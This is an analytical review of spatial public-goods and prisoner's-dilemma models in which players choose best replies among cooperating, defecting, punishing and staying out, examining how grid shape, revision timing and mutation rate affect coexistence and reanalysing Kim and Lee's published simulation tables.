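Without punishers, defecting always earns more than cooperating. The cooperators disappear, and everyone then does best by staying out of the game. Without defectors, punishers lose nothing by punishing, so the cooperators become punishers and the population again ends up as loners. Defectors and punishers both exploit cooperators, but each reduces the other's payoff.

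Loners are not needed in the same way. Without the loner strategy, a player does best by cooperating wherever it has both a defector and a punisher as neighbours, even if none of its neighbours cooperates. A cooperator loses 40, while a defector loses at least 150 and a punisher at least 50. Adding the loner strategy removes this incentive when the player has fewer than two cooperating neighbours.

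A frozen state can also contain no loners, even when players have the option to be loners. If the columns D, C, P, C repeat across a grid whose width is a multiple of four, every player is already using their unique best reply. Half of the players cooperate and earn 160 each, and the defectors and punishers earn 600 each.

Loners play a very different role under imitation, where two adjacent cooperators are enough to start replacing them. Here, two cooperators surrounded by loners each have only one cooperating neighbour, so they would earn more by staying out. Loners end general defection and raise everyone's payoff from 0 to 100, but they do not bring cooperators back.

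The grid is essential too. In a large well-mixed population with the same payoffs per partner, where only a few players revise their strategies at a time, those players cooperate if all four strategies are equally common. Cooperating then earns 21.25 per partner, while punishing and staying out each earn 12.5 and defecting loses 12.5.

When cooperators reach about 73% of the population, the other three strategies have 9% each. Punishing then has a slightly higher payoff than cooperating because defectors are rare, so players who revise their strategy become punishers. The share of cooperators falls to about 13%, at which point being a loner becomes the best reply. Everyone who revises from then on becomes a loner, and the other three strategies disappear. On the grid, players in different places have different best replies at the same time, so the population does not move together.

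### The simulated populations

Kim and Lee obtained these average counts from 1,000 players on a Moore grid without mutation:

| Revision probability | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 316 | 230 | 226 | 229 |
| 0.01 | 272 | 200 | 331 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 268 | 204 | 336 | 192 |
| 1 | 269 | 201 | 335 | 194 |

Defectors and punishers are almost equally common, as expected from the symmetry of their best replies. This supports the values of 150 and 50, because the lower values would favour punishers.

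Raising p from 0.01 to 1 hardly affects the result. With p = 0.001 there are more cooperators and far fewer loners, probably because the runs were too short. A player revises only about ten times in 10,000 steps at this rate, compared with about 100 at p = 0.01. Neighbours rarely revise in the same step at either rate, so the two populations should settle in much the same way given enough time.

Kim and Lee use a coexistence value φ, the fourth root of the product of the four strategy counts, to measure how evenly the strategies are represented. In a population of 1,000, φ is highest, at 250, when each strategy has 250 players. At p = 1, φ is 243.7. Kim and Lee call this the highest value, but their table lists 247.4 for p = 0.001 without mutation.

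φ can be high even when the strategies don't support one another. An even random start has a φ of about 250 before any players have revised their strategy. The frozen band is better evidence of mutual support but can have a much lower φ. A 50 by 50 torus with a single band has 50 cooperators, 50 defectors, 50 punishers and 2,350 loners, which gives a φ of about 131 out of a possible 625.

### Four, eight and sixteen neighbours

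Kim and Lee repeated the simulations with von Neumann neighbourhoods and with a lattice on which each player has 16 neighbours. The table shows the average counts for 1,000 players at p = 1 without mutation:

| Neighbours | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 94 | 737 | 96 | 147.9 |
| 8 | 269 | 201 | 335 | 194 | 243.7 |
| 16 | 192 | 160 | 487 | 162 | 221.6 |

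All four strategies survive in every case, and cooperators are most common with eight neighbours. Kim and Lee write that 16 neighbours increased both the number of cooperators and φ, but without mutation, both were lower with 16 neighbours than with the Moore grid's eight at all four revision probabilities.

Kim and Lee explain the large number of loners on the von Neumann grid by the smaller chance of having a cooperating neighbour. In an even random mixture, the chance of having none is 32% with four neighbours and 10% with eight. But the payoff for staying out probably changed too. Their formula multiplies 12.5 by the number of neighbours, so a loner earns 50 on the von Neumann grid and 100 on the Moore grid. Taking part is therefore worthwhile with one cooperating neighbour on the von Neumann grid, but requires two on the Moore grid. At the start, 32% of players on the von Neumann grid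 and 37% on the Moore grid have too few cooperating neighbours to make taking part worthwhile.

The grids differ more in how often cooperation is the best reply. It is the best reply only when a player has cooperators, defectors and punishers nearby, which is less likely with four neighbours than with eight. From an even random start, about 23% of players on the von Neumann grid would cooperate if everyone revised at once, compared with 48% on the Moore grid. With fewer cooperators, more players then have a reason to stay out.

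If a loner's total payoff had remained 100 on the von Neumann grid, cooperation would have been best only for a player with exactly two cooperators, one defector and one punisher as neighbours. Only 4.7% of players would have these neighbours at the start. With so few cooperators after the first revision, an average of 72 seems unlikely to have survived, so the results fit a total loner payoff of 50 better.

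With 16 neighbours and the same payoff of 12.5 per neighbour, about three quarters of the players would cooperate after a first simultaneous revision. Yet fewer cooperators remain at the end than on the Moore grid, so the first revision does not reliably predict the final count. The two lattices may also differ in more than the number of neighbours, because Kim and Lee created the 16-neighbour lattice with separate network software and give its number of links but not its layout.

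Punishing is better than cooperating, however, if a player has only one defector and fewer than six loners nearby. This is because cooperating can cost a player with 16 neighbours as much as 80, while punishing one defector costs 50. These costs violate Kim and Lee's own condition that cooperating must always cost less than punishing a defector.

Loners were even more common on networks where players have different numbers of links. At p = 1 without mutation, an average of only 30 cooperators remained on a random network of 1,000 players, and none on a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery. On a small-world network, where most links connect nearby players, there were 220 cooperators and 384 loners.

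The payoff formula makes it hard for players with many links to take part. A player with 100 neighbours earns 1,250 by staying out, so it needs at least 13 cooperating neighbours to earn more by playing. If such a player starts as a cooperator, however, it benefits 100 others. Kim and Lee show runs on the random network that ended very differently depending on where each strategy started, so the average of 30 runs does not describe a typical run well.

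### How much depends on the random start

All these simulations began with an even random mixture. The payoffs allow many other final states on the same Moore grid. A 50 by 50 torus can hold from 0 to 12 parallel bands, as long as at least one column of loners separates neighbouring bands. With 12 bands there are 600 cooperators, 600 defectors, 600 punishers and 700 loners. The payoffs are the same in each case, so the final counts depend on the population's history.

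Some initial populations end up with no cooperators. If everyone begins as a defector, a punisher or a loner, everyone ends up as a loner. If everyone begins as a cooperator and p = 1, they all switch to defection or punishment in the first step and, with no cooperators left, become loners in the second. With a small p, starting with all cooperators could leave bands of cooperators between patches of defectors and punishers.

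A mixed start can also have too few cooperators. If cooperators make up a random 5% of the Moore grid, fewer than 6% of players have two or more cooperating neighbours, so almost everyone becomes a loner when all players first revise their strategies simultaneously. If cooperators make up 25%, as in Kim and Lee's simulations, 63% of players have at least two cooperating neighbours.

The starting mixture matters much less in the snowdrift game, where players do best by doing the opposite of their opponent. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, simulated best replies on a 100 by 100 Moore grid with only cooperators and defectors. The final patterns varied from run to run, but the final share of cooperators hardly changed, even when the starting share was different.

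Their payoffs explain why. At one setting, a player did best by cooperating if at most one of its eight neighbours cooperated, and by defecting if two or more did. Sysi-Aho and colleagues constructed repeating patterns in which every player had a best reply. The share of cooperators in these patterns ranged from two ninths to one third, and the simulations settled at about 30%. In Kim and Lee's game, a shortage of cooperators makes staying out attractive rather than cooperating, so the shortage can become permanent.

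In this respect their game is closer to the stag hunt, in which players do best by matching what others do. Roca and colleagues found that when players chose best replies in the stag hunt, the outcome depended on the starting mixture. When a third of the players on a Moore grid began as cooperators, some runs stopped changing with both strategies present, while others ended with everyone cooperating.

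These frozen mixtures became rare as the grid grew. A straight border between cooperators and defectors could stay still, but a border with a step moved, and one moving border could spread cooperation across the whole grid. Kim and Lee give counts for only one grid size, so it is uncertain whether their mixture would remain on much larger grids. The small islands suggest that it would, because their stability depends only on nearby cells, and a larger grid has room for more of them.

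### Best replies without punishers

Cooperators do not need punishers if cooperation can be the best reply to defection. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, extended the snowdrift game with an option similar to staying out, which is to solve the problem alone. Two cooperators share a cost of 2 and earn b − 1 each. A single cooperator pays the whole cost and earns b − 2, while its partner earns b without paying. A player who solves the problem alone earns b − s, where s is between 1 and 2. If neither player cooperates, a defector earns nothing.

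As in Kim and Lee's model, a player with no cooperating neighbours does best by choosing the safe option. A population that consists only of such players therefore stays that way, apart from rare mutations. For cooperation to survive at moderate benefits, a player with one cooperating neighbour must earn more by cooperating than by either alternative. With k neighbours, this requires

b > (2k − 1)/(k − 1) and s > (2k − 1)/k.

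Cooperation requires the benefit b to exceed 2.33 and s to exceed 1.75 on a von Neumann grid, where each player has four neighbours. On a Moore grid, where each player has eight, the thresholds are 2.14 for b and 1.875 for s. The benefit can therefore be smaller on a Moore grid, but the safe option must reduce a player's payoff by more. In simulations where players always chose the best reply, the population switched from the safe option alone to all three strategies at the predicted values.

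Takesue also found that the safe option almost disappeared once b reached about 5 on the von Neumann grid and 2.6 on the Moore grid. Below these values, a player using it could survive when completely surrounded by defectors. Above them, some of those defectors did better by cooperating, which gave the surrounded player a cooperating neighbour and a reason to cooperate too.

On Kim and Lee's grid, a player needs two cooperating neighbours, with a defector and a punisher nearby, before it will cooperate. One cooperating neighbour can't be enough to start a cluster, because cooperating is never the best reply in a prisoner's dilemma without punishers.

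### A static pattern instead of moving domains

Under imitation, cooperators, defectors and loners coexist in a pattern that Szabó and Fáth describe as constantly moving. Where defectors, cooperators and punishers coexist, the borders between them do not move. Each strategy survives there because its users have no better choice, rather than because it gains users as quickly as it loses them.

The same band would collapse if all players copied their highest-scoring neighbour. A cooperator earns 160 and sees a defector and a punisher earning 300 each, so it copies one of them. The loners beside the band, who earn 100, also copy the defectors and punishers. After one step no cooperators are left to exploit, and imitation cannot bring them back. The defectors and punishers then earn zero or less, and loners replace them.

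The cycle under imitation needs a large grid, but a static pattern can persist on a grid of 1,000 cells because it has no chance fluctuations that could eliminate a strategy.

The two rules also lead to different outcomes in a game without punishers. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* includes cooperators, defectors and quasi-cooperators, who contribute less than full cooperators. When players imitated, defectors took over the von Neumann grid for some payoffs. When players compared what they could earn themselves, all three strategies were present throughout the range of payoffs studied.

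That result is partly due to noise. Players compared their current strategy with a randomly chosen alternative and sometimes switched to a worse one, so a strategy that had disappeared could always return. In Kim and Lee's model without mutation, a player switches only to a strategy that earns at least as much as any other, and cooperators remain because every alternative would earn them less, given their neighbours' strategies.

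## How mutation breaks up coexistence on the Moore grid

Without mutation, the band of defectors, cooperators and punishers does not change because every player is already playing its best reply. Mutation keeps giving players strategies that are not best replies, and their neighbours react. Kim and Lee found that a little mutation can turn the mixture of four strategies into a population almost entirely of loners. More frequent mutation brings the other three strategies back, mainly because random switching keeps reintroducing them.

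### From four strategies to loners

The simulations with mutation used the same rules as before and again ran for 10,000 steps, with mutation following revision in each step. The table gives the average number of cooperators:

| Mutation rate | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 272 | 268 | 269 |
| 0.0001 | 277 | 162 | 142 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 378 | 172 | 4 | 1 |
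| 0.01 | 268 | 380 | 140 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 251 | 271 | 376 | 212 |

At p = 1, raising the mutation rate from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of loners from 335 to 973 and reduced the number of cooperators from 269 to 5. At p = 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.01, there were 591 loners and 140 cooperators. Kim and Lee show pictures of a grid with 2,500 players at each of these settings. At p = 1, the four strategies coexist without mutation, but loners dominate when the mutation rate is 0.01. At p = 0.1, the four strategies coexist even with that mutation rate.

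Kim and Lee attribute the collapse to the loss of cooperators. When a cooperator mutates, its neighbours lose a benefit and change strategy in the next step. They suggest that a lower p delays this reaction and gives the pattern a better chance to survive. But it also delays repair, since the mutant has to revise its strategy before it can cooperate again. At a mutation rate of 0.001, lowering p from 1 to 0.1 saved almost no cooperators.

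### How one mutation unravels a band

Suppose players rarely revise in the same step, and one cooperator in the middle of a straight band becomes a loner. Only three players now have a reason to change:

```
D  C  P
D  C  P   <- now does best by staying out
D  L  P   <- the mutant, does best by cooperating
D  C  P   <- now does best by staying out
D  C  P
```

The mutant still has two cooperators, three defectors and three punishers as neighbours. It earns 100 as a loner but would earn 160 by cooperating. The cooperators directly above and below it have only one cooperating neighbour left, so each earns 65 but would earn 100 as a loner. The defectors and punishers beside the mutant still have at least two cooperating neighbours, so they keep their strategies.

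The three players are equally likely to revise first. With probability one third, the mutant does so, cooperates again and restores the band. Otherwise one of the two cooperators revises first and becomes a loner, lengthening the gap to two cells. Each loner in the gap has only one cooperating neighbour and does best by remaining a loner, so revision can no longer close the gap.

The cooperators at the two ends of the gap also have one cooperating neighbour each. They become loners when they revise, which leaves the next two cooperators with one cooperating neighbour each. Defectors and punishers who have lost their cooperating neighbours become loners as well. On a torus with 50 rows, 48 cooperators remain when the gap is two cells long, and they all become loners in about 24/p steps. That is about 240 steps at p = 0.1 and 2,400 at p = 0.01. The chance of repair is one in three in both cases,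 so a lower p slows the collapse without making it less likely.

Only another mutation can stop it. If one of the two loners in the gap mutates into a cooperator, the other has two cooperating neighbours again and does best by joining in. This is more likely when mutations are frequent compared with revisions.

*Parameterized Complexity of the Anchored k-Core Problem for Directed Graphs* (2013) describes a similar process in social networks, where people stay involved only as long as enough of their contacts do. One withdrawal can lead to another until everyone has dropped out. Any who remain form a k-core, a group in which everyone has at least k contacts within it. Cooperators on the Moore grid need two cooperating neighbours, and in a straight band they have exactly two, so losing any one of them is enough to start the process.

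Other mutations do less damage. If a defector or punisher in the band mutates into a loner, no other player has a reason to change, and the mutant returns to its old strategy when it revises. If a cooperator becomes a defector, the three punishers next to it do best by cooperating, because they now have both a defector and punishers nearby. If the punisher directly beside the mutant switches first, the cooperators above and below the mutant again have two cooperating neighbours and keep their strategy.

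Compact islands also withstand mutation better than bands. In the island with two defectors in the middle, a cooperator at a corner can mutate into a loner without giving any other cooperator an incentive to stop cooperating. Its two cooperating neighbours each still have at least two other cooperating neighbours, and the mutant cooperates again at its next revision.

This probably explains why cooperators disappeared more slowly in the simulations than straight bands would. If a mutant is equally likely to take any of the other three strategies, as the calculations below also assume, then at a mutation rate of 0.0001 a spreading gap should appear in a band of 50 cooperators about once every 900 steps. Few such bands would last for 10,000 steps, yet 142 cooperators were left at p = 0.1.

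When all players revise their strategies at once, a gap develops differently. The mutant returns to cooperation in the same step that the cooperators above and below it stop cooperating. In the next step those two cooperate again, while the mutant and the next cooperator on each side stop. The disturbance spreads along the band until every second cell in the middle column cooperates, and the two sets of cells alternate from step to step. If the number of rows is even, half of the cooperators survive in this pattern, and a second mutation of the same kind can remove them.

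Rare mutation can also destroy cooperation when players imitate each other. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, simulated a von Neumann grid with cooperators, defectors and a safe option similar to staying out. At some settings where everyone cooperated without mutation, a mutation rate of one in 100 million was enough for the safe option to take over.

### Why cooperators do not come back

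Once almost everyone is a loner, mutation still produces about as many cooperators as defectors or punishers. But a single cooperator among loners cannot start a new cluster. It has no cooperating neighbours and does best by staying out. Each of its eight neighbours has one cooperating neighbour and earns 100 whether it stays out, defects or punishes.

At p = 1, the mutant cooperator becomes a loner again in the next step, while its neighbours choose at random among the three equally good strategies. On average, 2.7 of them become defectors and 2.7 become punishers. In the step after that, no cooperator is left to exploit, so they all become loners and the mutation has no lasting effect.

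With 1,000 loners and a mutation rate of 0.01, about ten players mutate in each step, 3.3 into each of the other three strategies. The 3.3 cooperators from the previous step have also produced 8.9 defectors and 8.9 punishers among their neighbours. At any time there should therefore be about 3.3 cooperators, 12.2 defectors and 12.2 punishers.

The prediction is nearly the same for p = 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.001. Mutants appear a tenth as often but keep their strategy about ten times as long. The simulated averages are close to the prediction at both settings:

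| | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from single mutants | 3.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| p = 1, μ = 0.01 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| p = 0.1, μ = 0.001 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

There are fewer defectors and punishers at p = 0.1 because the cooperator's neighbours revise their strategies at different times. Those who revise late may already have both a defector and a punisher nearby, in which case they do best as loners.

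With p = 1 and a mutation rate of 0.001, the runs averaged 1.4 cooperators, compared with a prediction of 0.3. Over all 30 runs, the difference adds up to about 32 cooperators. Three surviving islands of ten cooperators each would be enough to explain it.

A few cooperators, defectors and punishers are thus always present, but they do not sustain themselves. In a different model, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2024), in *Suppressing defection by increasing temptation*, do not count a strategy as viable if its share is proportional to the mutation rate. The clearest example of such proportionality is on Kim and Lee's von Neumann grid. At p = 1, a tenfold increase in the mutation rate, from 0.001 to 0.01, raised the average number of cooperators from 0.3 to 3.6, defectors from 1.0 to 8.8 and punishers from 1.0 to 9.2.

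### The ratio of mutation to revision

Kim and Lee found that at mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, cooperators were most common when p equaled the mutation rate. They concluded that the two rates are related and left the explanation to later work.

A short calculation suggests why. Let x be the share of players using a strategy and r the share for whom that strategy is currently the best reply. In each step, revision changes x by p(r − x) on average. Mutation adds μ(1 − x)/3, because a third of the mutants from other strategies switch to this one, and removes μx. When both rates are small, the gains and losses balance at

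x = (3r + R) / (3 + 4R), where R = μ/p.

As long as few players change in the same step, the two rates affect the final mixture only through their ratio R. This holds even though the share r depends on how the strategies are arranged on the grid, because the arrangement also depends only on R. Lowering both rates tenfold slows everything down tenfold but leaves the final mixture unchanged.

Kim and Lee do not group their results this way, so the following table is an interpretation of their data. It lists all 16 settings with mutation, along with the average number of times a player mutates during a run:

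| μ/p | p | μ | Mutations per player | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 251 | 247 | 249 | 252 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 | 268 | 234 | 259 | 239 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 271 | 237 | 253 | 239 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 378 | 218 | 195 | 209 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 380 | 215 | 197 | 209 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 376 | 205 | 203 | 216 |
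| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 277 | 211 | 311 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 172 | 146 | 530 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 140 | 133 | 591 | 137 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 212 | 174 | 446 | 168 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 162 | 135 | 567 | 136 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 978 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 12 | 973 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 142 | 118 | 622 | 118 |
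| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 995 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 85 | 731 | 84 |

At a ratio of 1, the three settings agree closely, although the rates differ by a factor of 100. They average 378 cooperators, 212 defectors, 198 loners and 211 punishers. The two settings with a ratio of 10 also agree, and at a ratio of 100 each strategy has about 250 players. On all eight networks that Kim and Lee studied, including the three lattices, the number of cooperators at a ratio of 1 or of 10 hardly depended on the separate rates.

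### What frequent mutation brings back

At high ratios, one can predict the mixture without considering clusters. In an even random mixture on the Moore grid, cooperating is the best reply for 48% of players, staying out for 35%, and defecting and punishing for just under 9% each. With these shares and R = 10, the formula gives 266 cooperators, 257 loners and 239 each of defectors and punishers. The simulated counts are all within about 5 of these.

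At a ratio of 1, cooperators are common enough to affect which strategy is best for their neighbours, so the predicted shares must be ones that reproduce themselves. If players were placed at random, there would be 402 cooperators, 186 loners, 206 defectors and 206 punishers. The simulated population had 24 fewer cooperators and 12 more loners. The grid still limits each player to eight neighbours, but the arrangement of players explains little of the result.

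Cooperators do well at this ratio because mutation scatters cooperators, defectors and punishers across the grid. Most players then have at least two cooperators, a defector and a punisher nearby, and do best by cooperating. According to the formula, about 55% of players who revised chose to cooperate. At higher ratios, players revise too rarely for this to have much effect. Cooperators are also the most common in well-mixed populations with frequent mutation, even though players there imitate others and punishers contribute.

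Cooperators go from almost none to a substantial number as the ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Mutants can rebuild a cluster only if they are close together. A player surrounded mostly by loners has about a 0.03% chance of having two mutant cooperators as neighbours at the same time when the ratio is 0.01, and more than a 2% chance when it is 0.1. At the higher ratio, flares often overlap, and a player between them may have two cooperators, a defector and a punisher nearby and cooperate too.

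As mutation becomes more frequent, the number of cooperators falls from about 270 to almost zero, rises to about 380 when players mutate as often as they revise, and then declines towards 250.

### Runs that were too short

The settings agree less well at ratios of 0.1 and below. At a ratio of 0.01, for example, two settings ended with 4 or 5 cooperators and the third with 162. The mutation rate in the third setting was 0.0001, so each player mutated only once on average during the run. Mutations may have been too rare to break up most of the patterns that formed at the beginning.

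The rest of the table supports this explanation. At p = 0.1, one mutation per player reduced the number of cooperators from 268 to 142, or 53% of the original number. If each further mutation per player had the same proportional effect, ten mutations per player would leave 0.5 cooperators. Adding the 3.3 single mutants expected among loners gives 3.8, and the simulated average was 3.7. At p = 1, one mutation per player left 37% of the cooperators, so ten should leave almost none besides new mutants. The simulated average was 1.4.

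Most runs had probably lost some of their cooperators and would have continued to lose them. An average of 100 or 142 could also come from a mix of runs that had collapsed completely and runs that had not collapsed at all. This is unlikely because the t-values that Kim and Lee report imply that the number of cooperators varied between runs with a standard deviation of only about 30 at both settings (p = 1 and p = 0.1, each with a mutation rate of 0.0001).

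If so, the results for a mutation rate of 0.0001 do not describe stationary states. At that rate, runs of 100,000 steps should end with almost only loners when p is 0.01 or higher. The apparent advantage of a rate of 0.0001 over 0.001 would disappear. At p = 0.1 or p = 1, the four strategies would coexist in the long run only if mutation were absent or frequent.

Short runs also explain part of the disagreement at a ratio of 0.1. There were 277 cooperators with one mutation per player, 172 with ten and 140 with a hundred, as expected if the population was still settling in the first case and perhaps in the second. But at p = 1 there were 212 cooperators after a thousand mutations per player, so that run was not too short.

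This exception may arise because all players revise at once when p = 1, whereas the formula assumes that few change in the same step. The survey *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) reports work by Grilo and Correia in which a gradual change in the degree of synchrony sharply altered the level of cooperation.

Without mutation, timing matters little in Kim and Lee's model, as in the two-strategy games of Roca and colleagues. Sysi-Aho and colleagues varied the probability of revision from 0.001 to 1 in the snowdrift game and found that it affected only how fast the population settled. Mutation may make timing more important because the population never settles. The flickering band is one example of simultaneous revision changing the response to a mutant. But timing made little difference with 16 neighbours and a ratio of 0.1, where all four settings, including p = 1, ended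 with between 262 and 267 cooperators.

### What the coexistence value measures

Kim and Lee judge coexistence by φ. They wrongly say that φ is highest at p = 1 without mutation, since six of the other 19 settings on the Moore grid have a higher value. The highest is 249.9, at p = 0.001 and a mutation rate of 0.1, where players mutate a hundred times as often as they revise.

That value is almost the maximum of 250, but like the equally high φ of a random start, it provides very little information about the game. The best replies are much less even. If each of the four strategies were as common as it is among the best replies in an even random mixture, φ would be only about 188. Frequent mutation raises φ by evening out the differences in frequency that payoffs produce.

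Immigration has a similar effect in ecology. Chisholm (2026) explains in *The Usefulness of Evenness* that it usually makes the species in a community more equally common, because newcomers keep rare species from disappearing. In Chisholm's model, very high immigration makes the community less even again, because the immigrants come from a surrounding region with a few very common species and many rare ones. Mutation resembles immigration from a region where all four strategies are equally common, so high mutation rates push φ towards its maximum. Chisholm treats evenness as a possible indicator of how strong immigration is, and a φ close to 250 may likewise indicate strong mutation.

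φ can also hide differences between runs. The values in Kim and Lee's tables match the fourth root of the product of the average counts, which is not the same as the average φ of the individual runs. Suppose four runs each ended with a different strategy as the only survivor. Each run would have a φ of zero, but the average counts would be 250 of each strategy and φ would be 250. On the Moore grid this makes little difference, because the runs were similar. On networks where the outcome depends strongly on the starting positions, φ may suggest coexistence that few of the runs achieved.

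A high φ also does not mean that cooperation is common. Cooperators were most numerous when players mutated as often as they revised, but φ was then only about 241, lower than without mutation.

### Mutation with four and sixteen neighbours

The number of neighbours strongly affects how well cooperators withstand mutation. This table gives the average number of cooperators among 1,000 players at p = 1:

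| Mutation rate | 4 neighbours | 8 neighbours | 16 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 269 | 192 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 100 | 139 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 127 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 143 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 212 | 267 |

With four neighbours, one mutation per player was enough to remove almost all the cooperators. A cooperator needs a cooperator, a defector and a punisher among its four neighbours. It often has just one of each, so losing any of them gives it a reason to leave.

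With 16 neighbours, cooperators never came close to disappearing. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the standard deviation between runs was again about 30, so the average of 143 cooperators does not come from combining a few runs that had many cooperators with many runs that had none. With mutation, 16 neighbours produced more cooperators than eight in 15 of the 16 settings, as Kim and Lee stated, but their statement is wrong without mutation.

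The likely reason is that the patterns that form at the start are harder to break when players have 16 neighbours. Taking part is worthwhile with three cooperators among 16 neighbours, a smaller proportion than two among eight, and a player with more neighbours is less likely to depend on one particular cooperator, defector or punisher. New mutants are probably not the reason, because a player with 16 neighbours earns 200 by staying out, so a single cooperator among loners gives its neighbours no incentive to defect or punish.

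The number of neighbours also makes it harder to isolate the effect of network structure. At p = 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.001, only 4 cooperators remained on the Moore grid, compared with 66 on a scale-free network (where a few players have very many links), 121 on a random network and 249 on a small-world network. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to network structure, but players on these three networks had about 16 neighbours on average, twice as many as on the Moore grid. The regular lattice with 16 neighbours kept 156 cooperators at the same setting.

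## Mutation on grids where players copy their neighbours

When players copy their neighbours, mutation disturbs frozen patterns, as it does under best response, but it also brings back strategies that have died out. A grid of only cooperators or only loners is therefore no longer an absorbing state. Mutation also puts defectors inside clusters of cooperators, which protect their members only while defectors stay outside. Depending on the game, even very rare mutation can restore coexistence, leave the outcome unchanged or end cooperation.

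### Cooperators and defectors only

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How Mutation Alters Fitness of Cooperation in Networked Evolutionary Games*, measured the effect of mutation on a von Neumann grid of 961 players, with payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.005 and S = −0.005. They estimated, for every possible number of cooperators, the chance that the next imitation would add a cooperator, minus the chance that it would remove one.

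Without mutation, imitation increased the number of cooperators when their share was between 6.8% and 53.7%, so their share settled at 53.7%. Ichinose and colleagues then let each player who had just revised switch to the other strategy with a small probability, which lowered the share at which the population settled. At a mutation rate of 0.01, imitation reduced the number of cooperators whatever their share. The researchers conclude that cooperation dies out at this rate, although mutation would keep producing a few new cooperators.

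Mutation harmed cooperation most when cooperators were common, because mutant defectors had large clusters to break up. On a scale-free network, cooperators could still take over at a mutation rate of 0.01, even with a higher temptation of 1.25, but only if they started as a large enough share of the population. A cooperator with many cooperating partners earns so much that a single defector among them barely lowers its payoff.

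*How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* analyses the loss of clustering mathematically by tracing the strategies of two players back through everyone they were copied from, until the two lines meet. If no mutation happened along either line, the players must have the same strategy. If the two lines contain 100 acts of copying in total, the chance that none involved a mutation is 90% at a mutation rate of 0.001 but 37% at 0.01. At the higher rate, neighbours resemble each other much less, and cooperators lose the advantage of meeting mostly cooperators.

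Mutation always harmed cooperation on the networks Ichinose and colleagues studied, but it does not do so in every model. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, studied a population without a grid, in which players interact only with others who share a trait. More frequent mutation reduced cooperation in mild dilemmas and increased it in harsh ones. In both cases the share of cooperators approached one half, the share that random switching between two strategies produces by itself.

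### Punishers under rare and frequent mutation

*Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* tests whether mutation also breaks up the clusters that protect punishers. Helbing and colleagues used their earlier model, with groups of five and r = 3.5. It had cooperators, defectors, punishers who contribute and punishers who defect, but no loners. Each time a player revised its strategy, it switched to a random one with probability μ and otherwise followed the usual copying rule. The grids had 400 to 1,600 cells a side, with the larger ones used only for settings close to a change of outcome. Some runs needed up to a million steps to settle.

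With a fine and a cost of 0.6 each, punishers take over the grid when there is no mutation. Mutation changed this as follows:

| Mutation rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.001 | Punishers still dominate |
| From about 0.01 | Defectors take over most of the grid |
| Close to 1 | All four strategies are equally common |

The pattern was similar at other fines and costs. Rare mutation changed the mixture little, including where defectors and punishers coexist. A higher fine allowed punishers to withstand more mutation.

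The payoffs help explain why rare mutants do little harm. Among cooperators, a neighbour that compares itself with a lone defector copies it 99.7% of the time. Among punishers, with the fine and cost both at 0.6, the defector earns 11 and its neighbours earn 10.8. When they compare payoffs, a neighbour copies the defector 60% of the time, and the defector copies a neighbour 40% of the time. The mutant may gain a few cells, but punishers can win them back because they earn 6.55 along a straight border, while the defectors opposite earn 3.85.

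This protection depends on mutants being far apart. A player's payoff depends on the strategies in 13 cells, including its own. At least one of these cells mutates in about 1.3% of steps at a mutation rate of 0.001, and in about 12% of steps at a rate of 0.01. The higher rate leaves little time to remove one mutant before the next appears.

Helbing and colleagues compare frequent mutation to mixing the population. In a well-mixed population with r = 3.5, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 per group, while fines lower a defector's payoff by 0.6 times the share of players who punish. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors only if more than half of all players punish. Such a majority is unlikely to last, because punishing reduces a player's payoff whenever there are defectors to fine.

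In the well-mixed model of Traulsen and colleagues, where fines were much larger, frequent mutation alone supplied enough punishers for cooperators to become the most common strategy. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015) reports a similar result for a well-mixed population of cooperators, defectors and punishers. Almost everyone defected when mutation was rare, but cooperators and punishers together formed a majority when it was frequent. On Helbing and colleagues' grid, punishers already prevail without mutation, and frequent mutation breaks up the clusters they need.

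As the mutation rate approaches 1, ordinary defectors fall back to a quarter of the population. Punishing defectors make up another quarter, so half of the players still contribute nothing.

### Defectors as a catalyst

Once the defectors had disappeared and only slow random drift was left, very rare mutation made punishers win much faster. To isolate this stage, Helbing and colleagues filled a grid of 1,600 by 1,600 cells with 60% punishers and 40% cooperators and averaged 100 runs. The shares barely changed without mutation, but punishers soon took over when the mutation rate was one in a million.

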